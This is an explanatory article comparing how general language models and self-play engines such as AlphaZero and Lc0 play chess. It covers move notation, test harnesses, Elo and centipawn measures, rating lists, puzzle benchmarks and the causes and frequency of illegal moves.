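# Chess failures of general language models, compared with self-play engines

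## Language models, chess engines and how chess errors are measured

A general language model is a neural network trained to predict text of every kind, including web pages, books, code and forum discussions. Some of that text is about chess, including a great many game records, many from games between people. These models can therefore play chess to some extent, although nobody built them for it. A self-play engine is a program for one game whose neural network learned by playing against itself. The best known is AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source volunteer project, follows AlphaZero's design, and KataGo is a similar engine for the board game Go.

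Self-play engines play far better than any human, but they can still have blind spots, which are classes of positions where they play far below their usual strength. The Go engine KataGo, for example, beats top professionals but has lost to weak opponents who knew what kind of position to steer for. A natural explanation is that an engine that learns only from its own games gets no correction on positions those games never reach. If so, a system trained on human games and general text might have fewer blind spots, because people play odd openings, set traps, lose in many different ways and write about it afterwards. Or its blind spots might just be in other kinds of positions. To tell which, we need to know how each kind of system chooses a move and which errors the usual measures detect.

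### How a language model produces a move

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and runs the model again. After "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." the model will probably continue with "Bb5" or "Bc4", because those moves followed in thousands of game records. The procedure includes no board or list of the rules. If the network represents where the pieces stand, it learned to do so because this helped it predict text during training.

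A position can reach the model in two forms. One is the move list, the record of a game as its successive moves, usually in a format called PGN. Here is the Ruy López, one of the oldest openings:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`

The other form is FEN, a one-line description of a single position. The same position in FEN looks like this:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3`

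The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The board is followed by the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights, a dash because no en passant capture is possible, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. With a move list, the reader has to replay the game to find out that White's bishop is now on b5. This task, called state tracking, gets harder as the game gets longer. FEN gives the position directly but leaves out the history, so it doesn't show whether a position has occurred before.

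Moves also have two common notations. If Black replies by moving the knight from g8 to f6, the move is `Nf6` in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which human players use. SAN gives the piece and its destination, with an extra letter or digit if two knights could get there. The same move is `g8f6` in the notation of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), which engines use and which gives the two squares but not the piece. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* gives `e1g1` for White castling short and `e7e8q` for a pawn that becomes a queen.

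The harness is the program that sets the model's prompt and handles its answer, and harnesses differ a lot. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models a FEN but no list of legal moves, and asked for the best move in both notations with a justification of at most three sentences. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play whole games and let them request a diagram of the board or the complete list of legal moves before moving. A model that fails the first test may pass the second, where it only has to copy a move from the list.

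Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which governs how much text they write before they answer. Every token they write becomes input for the next one, so they can use the text as scratch paper to list the pieces, try a move and look for the reply. At moderate effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per position even on well-known openings, or some ten pages by Pleiss and colleagues' conversion. More effort reduced errors in the games of Kolasani and colleagues, where o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. This reasoning is a kind of look-ahead, but the model has to keep the imagined board up to date in its own text, and nothing stops it from moving a piece that it "captured" two lines earlier.

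### How a self-play engine produces a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) feed the network a stack of 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side in each of the last eight positions, plus a few more for castling rights and repetitions. The network therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the board. It outputs a policy **p**, which gives a probability for every move, and a value *v*, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

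The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through a tree of possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high policy probability, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the average for every move along the path. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. The more simulations went through a move, the more likely the engine was to play it.

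Training starts from random parameters θ, with the program playing both sides. Every position from these games comes with two targets: the final result *z*, and the proportions π in which the search visited the possible moves. The network then adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the policy towards the search's move probabilities. The third only keeps the parameters small. Because the search plays somewhat better than the network alone, the network always has slightly better games to learn from than it could produce by itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the supply of games as a queue, with new games entering at one end and old ones dropping out at the other. After 44 million games, AlphaZero played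 a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion engine with a handcrafted evaluation, and lost none. AlphaZero had trained without human games, but Silver and colleagues found that each of the twelve most popular human openings appeared frequently in its self-play, so learning without human games doesn't necessarily lead to entirely different positions.

AlphaZero did not learn the rules of chess, because programmers wrote them in. The network's output has room for 4,672 conceivable moves, and hand-written code (the move generator) works out which of them are legal in the current position. The program sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest. The engine therefore can't make an illegal move, even if the raw network gives one a high probability. Lc0 played no illegal moves in the 1,500 positions Pleiss and colleagues gave it, but that was because of the move generator.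 Comparing a language model's illegal moves with an engine's clean record therefore gives almost no evidence about how human games and self-play compare as training material.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network makes spurious errors, but argue that averaging its evaluations over a large search tree tends to cancel them. Alpha-beta search, the older method, instead carries the biggest error to the top of the tree, they argue. But errors cancel only if they are in different directions. When a network has a blind spot and misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, and most of the tree consists of such positions, averaging does not correct the error.

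### Ratings and centipawns

The Elo rating turns game results into a number for playing strength. A player rated *R* who meets an opponent rated *R*ᵢ has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A player rated 1,000 against one rated 1,200 gets an expected score of 0.24, or 24 points from 100 games.

Kolasani and colleagues use the formula in reverse to rate a language model. The model plays an engine set to several known strengths, and they hold those ratings fixed and solve for the *R* at which the model's expected total equals its actual total. A model that wins every game gets no finite rating. The samples are also small, and by their own error formula, thirty games against an equal opponent leave an uncertainty of about 124 points either way. An Elo rating is also meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents behind it. The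 ratings of their engine's levels are estimates from games on chess.com, so the models' ratings belong to that scale and don't translate directly into the ratings of tournament players.

For single moves the usual measure is centipawn loss, a centipawn being a hundredth of a pawn. A strong engine evaluates the position before and after the move, from the mover's side, and the difference is the loss. The version that Pleiss and colleagues use is

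$$\ell = \min(\max(0,\ \text{eval}_{\text{before}} - \text{eval}_{\text{after}}),\ 1000)$$

with Stockfish as the judge. Take the Ruy López position above, with Black to move. Stockfish recommends `Nf6` and sees White ahead by 0.28 of a pawn. The popular pawn move `a6`, which Lc0 and GPT-4o chose, costs 13 centipawns. GPT-5 at minimal effort chose `Nd4`, an old sideline, for a loss of 43. By their rule of thumb anything under 10 is as good as the engine's own move, 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and losses well above 100 are blunders. The program that they used as a baseline, which picks legal moves at random, happened to choose `Nf6`. So it beat everybody in this position, and one shouldn't read much into single moves.

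Average loss can also mislead, because the study scores an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as getting checkmated. If a model makes 95 decent moves that lose 20 centipawns each and five illegal ones, its average loss is 69. That looks like steady mediocre play, although none of its moves lost close to 69 centipawns. The study therefore also reports the loss on legal moves alone.

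Losing the same number of centipawns matters less in a winning position than in an even one. Kolasani and colleagues follow the chess site Lichess and convert evaluations into winning chances, calling a move a blunder if it lowers those chances by at least 30 percentage points. Under that conversion, losing 300 centipawns from an even position lowers them by about 25 points, a "mistake" on the Lichess scale. Losing 300 from a position that was winning by 1,000 reduces them by only about five points, which doesn't count as an error. Two studies can therefore report different error rates for the same model if one measures errors in centipawns and the other in winning chances.

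### What counts as a blind spot

The definition of a blind spot covers a class of positions and compares a system's play there with its own usual play. An engine that loses 10 centipawns on a typical move but 300 whenever the pawns lock up the whole board would have a blind spot, even if it still beat most people in such positions. The weakness would be easy to miss, because if one test position in a hundred has locked pawns, the average loss only rises from 10 centipawns to about 13. The engine's Elo rating might not change at all, since opponents who don't know about the weakness have no reason to lock the pawns.

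Other errors are simply weak play. In one test position, reached by ten random moves from each side, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 recommended the pawn move `e4`. Black can then win a piece by capturing on d4, so the move loses 713 centipawns. Such a terrible move was typical of GPT-3.5. Its average loss over all the positions in the study by Pleiss and colleagues was 808 centipawns, counting illegal moves as 1,000.

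A rule violation is an answer that the rules forbid in the position. In the Ruy López, for example, GPT-3.5 answered `Qc8`, but Black's own bishop stands on c8, so the queen can't go there. The answer is readable, and it would be a normal move if the bishop had already left c8.

A formatting error is a mistake in how a move is written. For example, `nf6` plainly refers to the knight move `Nf6`, but a strict program may reject it because of the lowercase "n". The *PGN-Standard*, the specification of the game-record format that Steven J. Edwards devised in 1993, suggests that software should repair such errors by changing letter case or adding a missing check sign. Whoever writes a test harness decides whether it makes these repairs.

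Published figures often combine these categories. Pleiss and colleagues count unreadable answers as illegal moves. This makes little difference for most of the models they tested, but 14.4% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were unreadable, and 201 of its 1,500 answers had hit a limit on output length. Kolasani and colleagues report that models without reasoning training, playing against an opponent that moved at random, lost 72% of their games by failing to follow instructions and about 3% by checkmate. The 72% includes both malformed answers and repeated attempts at illegal moves.

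The categories also overlap in principle. A rule violation occurs in a single answer, while a blind spot covers a class of positions, so illegal moves that cluster in one kind of position are evidence of a blind spot. Even formatting errors can be informative. Of Claude's 201 cut-off answers, 200 came from boards with randomly placed pieces, where it apparently needed to write more before choosing a move.

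The harder problem is that some positions are difficult for every player. Lc0 lost about 4 centipawns per move in well-known openings and about 54 on the random boards. The gap could reflect a blind spot in Lc0, or any slip could lose more on a board full of undefended queens and exposed kings. Pleiss and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing a model's loss on legal moves by the loss of random legal play on the same class of positions. They say this controls for difficulty only in part. The loss from random play reflects how much a careless move loses on a given board, but much less how hard the good move is to find.

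## How strong language models are at chess, and why the ratings disagree

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and within days people online noticed that it played chess at roughly the level of a skilled human player. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) points out that until then, anyone who wanted a neural network to play good chess had to build it for games. OpenAI had designed this one to write English. Carlini, a casual player, lost to it, whereas GPT-4, released six months earlier, couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

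gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which means that it continues whatever text it gets, while a chat model replies to messages. Carlini gave it the header of a PGN record, with Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by the moves so far, and took the continuation as its move. The likeliest continuation is often a good move, because most game records online come from decent players, but not always. In the Bongcloud, a joke opening, White moves the king out on the second move for no reason. The sensible reply is to develop the pieces. The model moved its own king out too, and Carlini's guess is that it did so because people who face the Bongcloud usually join in the joke.

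In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) estimated the model's rating on a budget of $100, using 439 games against Stockfish at reduced levels. In 16% of the games, the model at some point wrote something other than a legal move, most often the result "1-0", as if the game were over. The model scored 32% if those games count as losses, which gives a rating of 1696, and 38% if they are excluded, which gives 1743. Acher's overall estimate is 1750, give or take 50, at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. At temperature 0.8, which allows less likely tokens, the rating dropped to 1519. Replacing Carlsen and a world championship match in the game header with invented players in Rennes barely changed the rating, from 1742 to 1752.

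The chat models of the time did much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4 scored 4.5 points in 94 games against Stockfish, which corresponds to a rating of about 1300, and gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made an illegal move in 28 of 30 games. Acher attributed their weaker play mainly to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. But text-davinci-003, an older completion model, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, so being a completion model was not enough to ensure legal play.

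### Chess skill that the chat format hides

A year later the blogger Dynomight set 13 language models against Stockfish's lowest level, in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the only one that played well. Dynomight offered four explanations:

- Large models learn chess from raw text, and the later training to follow instructions destroys it.
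- OpenAI trained this particular model on more chess games.
- Some versions of the transformer, the network design behind all these models, suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete with each other inside a model.

The first explanation fits models from other developers poorly, because their raw versions, before any training for chat, were not much better at chess than the finished chatbots.

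Dynomight then tried to get better chess out of GPT-4o, a chat model, by changing the prompt. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes the two changes that helped most. One was including three example positions, each with a valid answer. The other, which Dynomight called regurgitation, was having the model repeat the whole game so far before adding its own move. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

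The prompts didn't change GPT-4o's parameters, so the model must already have had the skill, and the ordinary chat format had failed to bring it out. Regurgitation, in which the model writes out the game so far before giving its next move, probably works because it turns the task back into continuing a game record, which the model practised in training.

Willison found a possible source of the skill in an OpenAI paper from December 2023. GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this explains why no other company's model had shown any talent for chess by then. The filter also matters for the question of blind spots, because it removes games in which weak players make strange moves and stronger players punish them.

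### Ratings from whole games

Since then, several groups have set up rating lists for language models. The oldest still running, LLM Chess, began with a very easy test. Saplin, who later co-wrote a paper on it, had models play Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model could ask for the list of legal moves, but in 2024 none of them won a game. Stockfish won every game against the same opponent, in 32 moves on average.

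Kolasani and colleagues had tested more than 50 models by the time of their December 2025 paper. Models with reasoning training beat an opponent that moved at random in 45% of games on average, and the others did so in fewer than 1%. OpenAI's o3 won all its games at medium effort and 90% at low effort. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which lasted 97 moves on average out of the 100 allowed, so it mostly moved pieces without making progress until it reached the limit. The best models then played Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength, and o3 at low effort had the highest rating, 758. Kolasani and colleagues call this slightly above the average player on chess.com. The rating understates o3's best play, because o3 did better against the random opponent at medium effort but didn't play the engine at that setting.

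ChessBench also rates models. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote from the project's figures in July 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 1149, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second at 1119, and GPT-5.4 fourth at 1029. GPT-5.4 has the best record on legality of all the models listed but not the highest rating, so the quality of legal moves must matter too, although the summary attributes the low ratings to illegal moves.

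Language models play each other in the Game Arena, run by Google's data-science platform Kaggle. It opened in August 2025 with a knockout between eight models, and an announcement in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said they played "not very well atm!" Because a knockout measures strength poorly, the organisers also ran an all-play-all ranking. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred games between every pair of models, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives the count as more than 40. The knockout winner, o3, received an estimated human rating of 1686, and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, received 1395. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the list, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models.

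The most detailed recent list is *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which in November 2026 covered 136 combinations of model and effort setting. A few programs with fixed ratings tie the list to the scale of the chess site Lichess. They include a random mover, set at 400, and two versions of Maia, a neural network trained to play like people of a given strength. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 2243, but it had played only 13 games, and its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449. Two other models near the top have about 60 games each, Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort with 2037 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high effort with 1996. The highest-rated model that answers without reasoning is still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which costs about four cents a game. Its rating of 1643 is a bit below Acher's estimate from three years earlier.

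Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium. But GPT-5.5 shows no improvement with more effort, and its rating stays between about 380 and 520 at every setting from low to extra high.

### Why one model gets several ratings

o3 appears on three of these scales, and its highest rating is more than 900 points above its lowest.

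| Rating list | o3's rating | Opponents | Help with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | 758 (low effort) | Dragon at fixed levels | List of legal moves on request, three attempts at each step |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 1334 | Fixed-rating programs and other language models | One retry |
| Kaggle Game Arena, as reported by Chessdom | 1686 | Other language models | No tools, no checking of moves |

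The list that gives models the most help with the rules has the lowest rating, so that help can't be the main reason for the gap. Differences in effort probably explain part of it. The rating scales explain another part, because Elo ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable, as *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the web page that continues the work of Kolasani and colleagues, warns. The Lichess list includes rough conversions to the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and the conversion alone lowers GPT-6 Astra's rating from 1996 to about 1763.

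Forfeits also cause a less obvious problem. The Elo formula assumes that a much stronger player nearly always wins, but a language model that loses by illegal moves can lose to anybody. In Acher's results, GPT-4 scored 58.5 points against a random mover in the 59 games it played without an illegal move, which by the formula puts it about 830 points above the random mover. It made an illegal move in another 26 games, and counting those as losses lowers its score to 69%, which is only about 140 points above. Against Stockfish, counting the illegal games as losses lowered GPT-4's rating by just 66 points, because it was losing nearly all of those games anyway.

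Forfeits lower a rating most when the opponents are weak. On the Lichess list GPT-4 has a rating of 6, about 1,300 points lower than in Acher's test. The prompt there is also different. The model has to answer with the two squares of a move instead of continuing a game record, and it gets far more first answers wrong. On that list, 70 of the 136 entries are rated below the random mover. Most of these models lose many games by forfeit, while the random mover never does because it picks from the legal moves, so a lower rating doesn't mean that a model's moves are worse than random ones.

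A retry can remove most of this penalty. On the Lichess list, 99.2% of o3's moves were legal at the first attempt. At that rate, o3 would forfeit about 27% of forty-move games if the harness ended the game at the first illegal move. If the harness allowed one retry, and the second answer were no more likely to fail than the first, o3 would forfeit well under 1%. That assumption is generous, because a model that has misread the board may well misread it again.

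The effect of legal-move lists is harder to predict. Kolasani and colleagues changed one feature of their harness at a time and had two models at low effort play thirty games against the random mover in each version. In the normal version, o4-mini scored 73%. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves from the start, so that the model only had to choose a move, it scored 97%, a gain of about 410 points by the Elo formula. The same change raised the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini less, from 62% to 72%. Removing the list of legal moves altogether cut Grok's score to 37%, as one would expect, but raised o4-mini's to 87%. With only thirty games per version, some of this is noise. Still, o4-mini seems to have had more trouble with repeatedly asking for information than with the rules of chess.

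Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model runs out of time or tokens. Kolasani and colleagues kept games against Dragon that ended in a technical failure such as a timeout, although they had excluded such games against the random mover. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had GPT-5.5 play two games against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 won the first, but it used up its token allowance partway through the second. The program then started making random moves for it, and Claude won, so the 1–1 score is very weak evidence of how well either model plays chess.

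The lists disagree on the order of the models as well as on their ratings. On ChessBench, GPT-5.5 is 90 points ahead of GPT-5.4 and close behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Lichess list, GPT-5.4 at high effort has a rating of 1148, GPT-5.5 at the same setting has 378, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than 2000. The margins of error on the Lichess list are at most about 200 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It seems that a model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

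A language model's usual strength can differ by several hundred rating points between two harnesses, which complicates the search for blind spots. A fair test therefore has to use the same prompt, effort setting and retry rules for ordinary positions and suspected blind spots, so that weak play caused by the harness isn't mistaken for a blind spot.

People often describe language models as playing at amateur to club strength, and for whole games that is still roughly right for the strongest models at high effort. The Lichess ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, the two models with the most games near the top of the list, convert to FIDE ratings of about 1825 and 1763, the level of a decent club player. Gemini 4 Carbon might be stronger, but it has played only 13 games, too few to tell. ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, which would make it a novice. The Lichess figure deserves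 more weight because it is based on games against opponents whose own ratings come from thousands of games on the site.

*ChessArena* (Liu et al., 2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a version of Maia that plays at the level of a human amateur. That result is now outdated, since twenty entries on the Lichess list have higher ratings than Maia-1100. But the average model is still below amateur level, because so many models can't reliably finish a game.

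Nearly all the opponents used to calculate these ratings are also programs. A human who discovers that a model always misplays a certain kind of endgame will aim for that endgame in every game, and none of these rating lists measures how well the models would play against such an opponent.

### Single positions

Testing models on single positions avoids several of these problems, because there is no opponent and one illegal move doesn't cancel forty good ones. The main current test is *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 positions from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A program generates the positions by playing the first six moves of a game at random, then having Stockfish finish the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions with a single best move that the weakened version missed. The program discards positions where the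 answer is to capture an undefended piece or to take a valuable piece with a less valuable one, because those are usually too easy. Every five games yield about one usable position.

The model gets the position as a FEN, with no list of legal moves and no history, and may write up to a million tokens before it answers. Only the best move earns credit. The second-best move and an illegal move both score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that nearly found the best move from one that lost track of the board.

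Epoch AI also gave the puzzles to five human players, twenty puzzles each, without an engine.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2000 (chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% (of 19) | 6.5 minutes |

The other four ratings are from the US Chess Federation. The player rated 2035 outscored the one rated 2265 by 25 percentage points, but twenty puzzles are too few to rank players reliably. A score of 75% on twenty puzzles has a margin of error of about 19 points. The humans also happened to get a harder selection than the full set, and AI models score 5.4 points lower on that selection, on average.

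When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. Epoch AI released a second version on 14 October 2026 and re-ran every model it could, after an outside audit found that several settings of Anthropic's Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move. In the new version, a model that hits its output limit gets a prompt to continue, and one that has used up its whole budget has to answer immediately. Epoch AI describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and no longer shows the old ones. The broad rise since 2025 is therefore real, but the difference between an old score and a new one is not an exact measure of it.

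In November 2026, Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which compares that model with a few others, listed a best puzzle score of 79% but didn't name the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51%. An OpenAI model from 11 December 2025 scored 60%, and an Anthropic model from 5 February 2026 scored 21%. Going by the release dates, these are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The low Anthropic score was recorded after the repair, so running out of tokens probably doesn't explain it.

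Subtracting the 5.4 points for the easier set gives the best model an estimated score of about 74% on the humans' puzzles, level with the two best players. It did about as well as a player rated 2400, so "amateur to club strength" now understates its ability on single positions. But this comparison uses scores from a small test and doesn't establish a rating. The humans also spent only a few minutes per puzzle, while the model could write several books' worth of text. The old description still fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores about 46% after the same correction, close to the player rated 1700. That agrees fairly well with its results in whole games.

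The two kinds of test give very different results for GPT-5.2. It scored slightly higher on the puzzles than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with 100 puzzles the difference could be chance. In whole games on the Lichess list, its rating at high effort is 1072, about a thousand points below Gemini's. Forfeits can't explain the low rating, because 99.7% of its first answers in those games were legal. The two tests may have used different effort settings or suited different models.

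A single blunder also matters more in a game than in a set of puzzles. At medium effort, o4-mini blunders about once every 24 moves, so roughly four out of five forty-move games would contain at least one blunder, which is often enough to lose against a competent opponent.

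## Illegal moves, their frequency and their causes

An illegal answer can end a game immediately, whereas a blunder loses only if the opponent finds the right reply. People also tend to see an illegal answer, such as moving a bishop through a pawn, as a sign that the program doesn't know what is on the board. They draw less from a missed fork, which anyone can overlook. Whether their conclusion is fair depends on the kind of illegal answer, and most published counts combine several kinds.

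### Kinds of illegal answer

Most of the examples below use the Ruy López position from the first section, after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, with Black to move.

| Cause | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or ambiguous notation | `Ne7` | Both black knights can go to e7, so Black has to write `Nge7` or `Nce7` |
| A piece that is not there | `Nxe4` | No black knight can reach e4. With a knight on f6 the capture would be normal |
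| A blocked path | `Bg4` | Black's own pawn on d7 stands in the bishop's way |
| A move that ignores check | `Nf6`, after 3... d6 4. Bxc6+ | White's bishop attacks the king, and the knight move does nothing about it |
| A lost castling right | `O-O` for White, whose rook has gone from h1 to g1 and back | The pieces stand where they stood before, but White may no longer castle on that side |
| An expired en passant right | `exd6`, after 1. e4 Nf6 2. e5 d5 3. d4 Bf5 | A pawn may capture a neighbour that has just advanced two squares, but only on the very next move |

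Moving a pinned piece is a less obvious way of ignoring check. In the Ruy López position, Black may play `Nd4`, as GPT-5 did at minimal effort. If Black plays the pawn move `d6` first, the same knight move becomes illegal, because it would open the line from White's bishop to the black king. To tell whether castling or en passant is legal, the player needs the history of the game or the extra fields of the FEN as well as the position of the pieces.

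Standard algebraic notation can also hide the cause of an illegal move. A model that answers `Nxe4` might be wrongly representing a knight on f6, or it might have the knight's movement wrong. UCI notation includes the starting square, so the first error would appear as `f6e4`, a move from an empty square.

Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* shows that few of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's illegal answers were moves that broke the rules of chess. The model gave an illegal answer in 70 of 439 games against Stockfish (16%). In 53 of these, it wrote the result "1-0" or the start of it. Six answers were pawn promotions that broke off before naming the new piece, such as `gxh8=`, and five were the beginning of a comment. The remaining six, in 1.4% of all games, were moves that broke the rules.

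The "1-0" answers look a lot like resignations. The model played Black in all but one of those games, and when Acher checked 48 of them with Stockfish, White had a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in another 25. The model may have copied some of the answers from the game header in the prompt, which already gave the result as "1-0". Under either explanation, the model wasn't confused about where the pieces were.

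Acher also examined eight illegal moves by hand, apparently the six above and two more from games with random opening moves. Three moved a pinned piece, three jumped over another piece, one captured one of the model's own pawns, and one sent a pawn to a square it couldn't reach. None involved castling or en passant.

GPT-4 gave illegal answers in 32% of its games against Stockfish, about twice the rate of the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. These figures include answers that weren't moves, such as GPT-4's "Checkmate!", but at least 28 of GPT-4's 30 illegal answers were ordinary chess moves that the position didn't allow. Counting only such moves, GPT-4 failed in about 30% of its games and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 1.4%, so the real gap was about twentyfold.

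Against an opponent that moved at random, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct gave answers counted as illegal in 16 of 61 games, or 26%. This rate was higher than against Stockfish, but none of the 16 answers actually broke the rules. Thirteen were unfinished promotions, probably because the model was winning so easily that it kept getting pawns to the last row.

### Rates per move and rates per game

If a model has a probability *p* of an illegal answer on every move, and each move is independent of the others, the chance of at least one illegal answer in a game of *n* moves is

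$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 16% of games contain an illegal answer (*P*) and a game lasts 40 moves (*n*), the rate per move (*p*) is about 0.4%. Acher's direct count is slightly lower, at 0.3% of 23,066 moves, because the games averaged over fifty moves. Thus 99.7% of the model's moves were legal, although one game in six contained an illegal answer. Counting only the six real violations, the model broke the rules about once in 3,800 moves.

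Neither the per-game nor the per-move rate of illegal moves works well for every model. The older text-davinci-003 made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, which lasted 12 moves on average, so its rate per move was about 8%. A model with three times that rate would have almost the same rate per game, because nearly all games already include an illegal move. Among good models, legal rates of 99.7% and 99.97% per move look alike, but over forty moves the first model would make an illegal move in one game in nine, and the second in one game in 84.

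The ChessBench project measures coherence, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. *ChessBench*, the summary of its figures, lists scores of 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.716 for o3. Neither factor can exceed 1, so at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and 28.4% of o3's contained an illegal move. The true figures are probably close to these limits. For example, if GPT-5.4 made forty moves per game, each with the same independent chance of being illegal, its figure would be 8.3%.

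The independence assumption is wrong, partly because the chance of an illegal answer depends on how the game is going. In Acher's games, the model could leave a promotion unfinished only when a pawn was promoting, and it wrote "1-0" almost only when it was losing as Black.

The rate of illegal moves also depends on the position. Liu and colleagues, whose ChessArena project had models play each other, found illegal moves in 5.4% of answers during the first 40 moves and in 1.4% between moves 120 and 160. The rate was 4.8% in positions with more than 30 legal moves and 2.1% in those with 10 to 20. They attribute these differences to the simplicity of endgames. Part of the decline over the course of a game may occur because weak models that forfeit early are absent from the figures for late moves.

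When models had only the list of moves and no FEN, those with reasoning training had more trouble in long games. The positions in which o3 found a legal move came after an average of 88 turns of conversation, and those in which it failed came after 129. For DeepSeek-R1, the averages were 72 and 112. So one can't extrapolate a model's illegal-move rate from short games to long ones, or even be sure whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

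Errors also cluster when a harness allows retries. In 1,000 games of 40 moves, an error rate of 0.4% per move produces 160 illegal answers. These would affect about 148 games if they occurred independently, but only 16 if a model that misreads a position typically gives ten illegal answers before it recovers.

### What a list of legal moves changes

In ChessArena, each model normally received the position as a FEN and the last ten moves. After a bad answer, it had up to five retries before it forfeited. Liu and colleagues tested several models with and without a complete list of legal moves. They reported unreadable answers and illegal moves separately, each as a share of all attempts, including retries.

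| Model | Illegal, with list | Illegal, without list | Unreadable, with list | Unreadable, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 0.3% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 9.2% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6% | 18.4% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| o3 | no games | 1.6% | no games | 51.1% |

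Qwen3-8B-Chess is a small Alibaba model that Liu and colleagues trained further on chess, partly by rewarding legal moves. It seems to have learned little beyond copying from the list, given its jump from 0.2% to 30.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that it still relies on memorization.

But the retries explain part of the jump. The model played 16 games without the list and forfeited nine of them, after six moves on average. It won the other seven, after about fifteen moves, because the opponent forfeited. In total, it gave roughly 160 legal moves and 70 illegal answers. Since a forfeit takes at least five illegal answers in a row, at least 45 of those 70 came from just nine positions. On a fixed set of 1,000 positions with one answer each, the share of illegal answers rose much less, from 7.1% to 12.4%.

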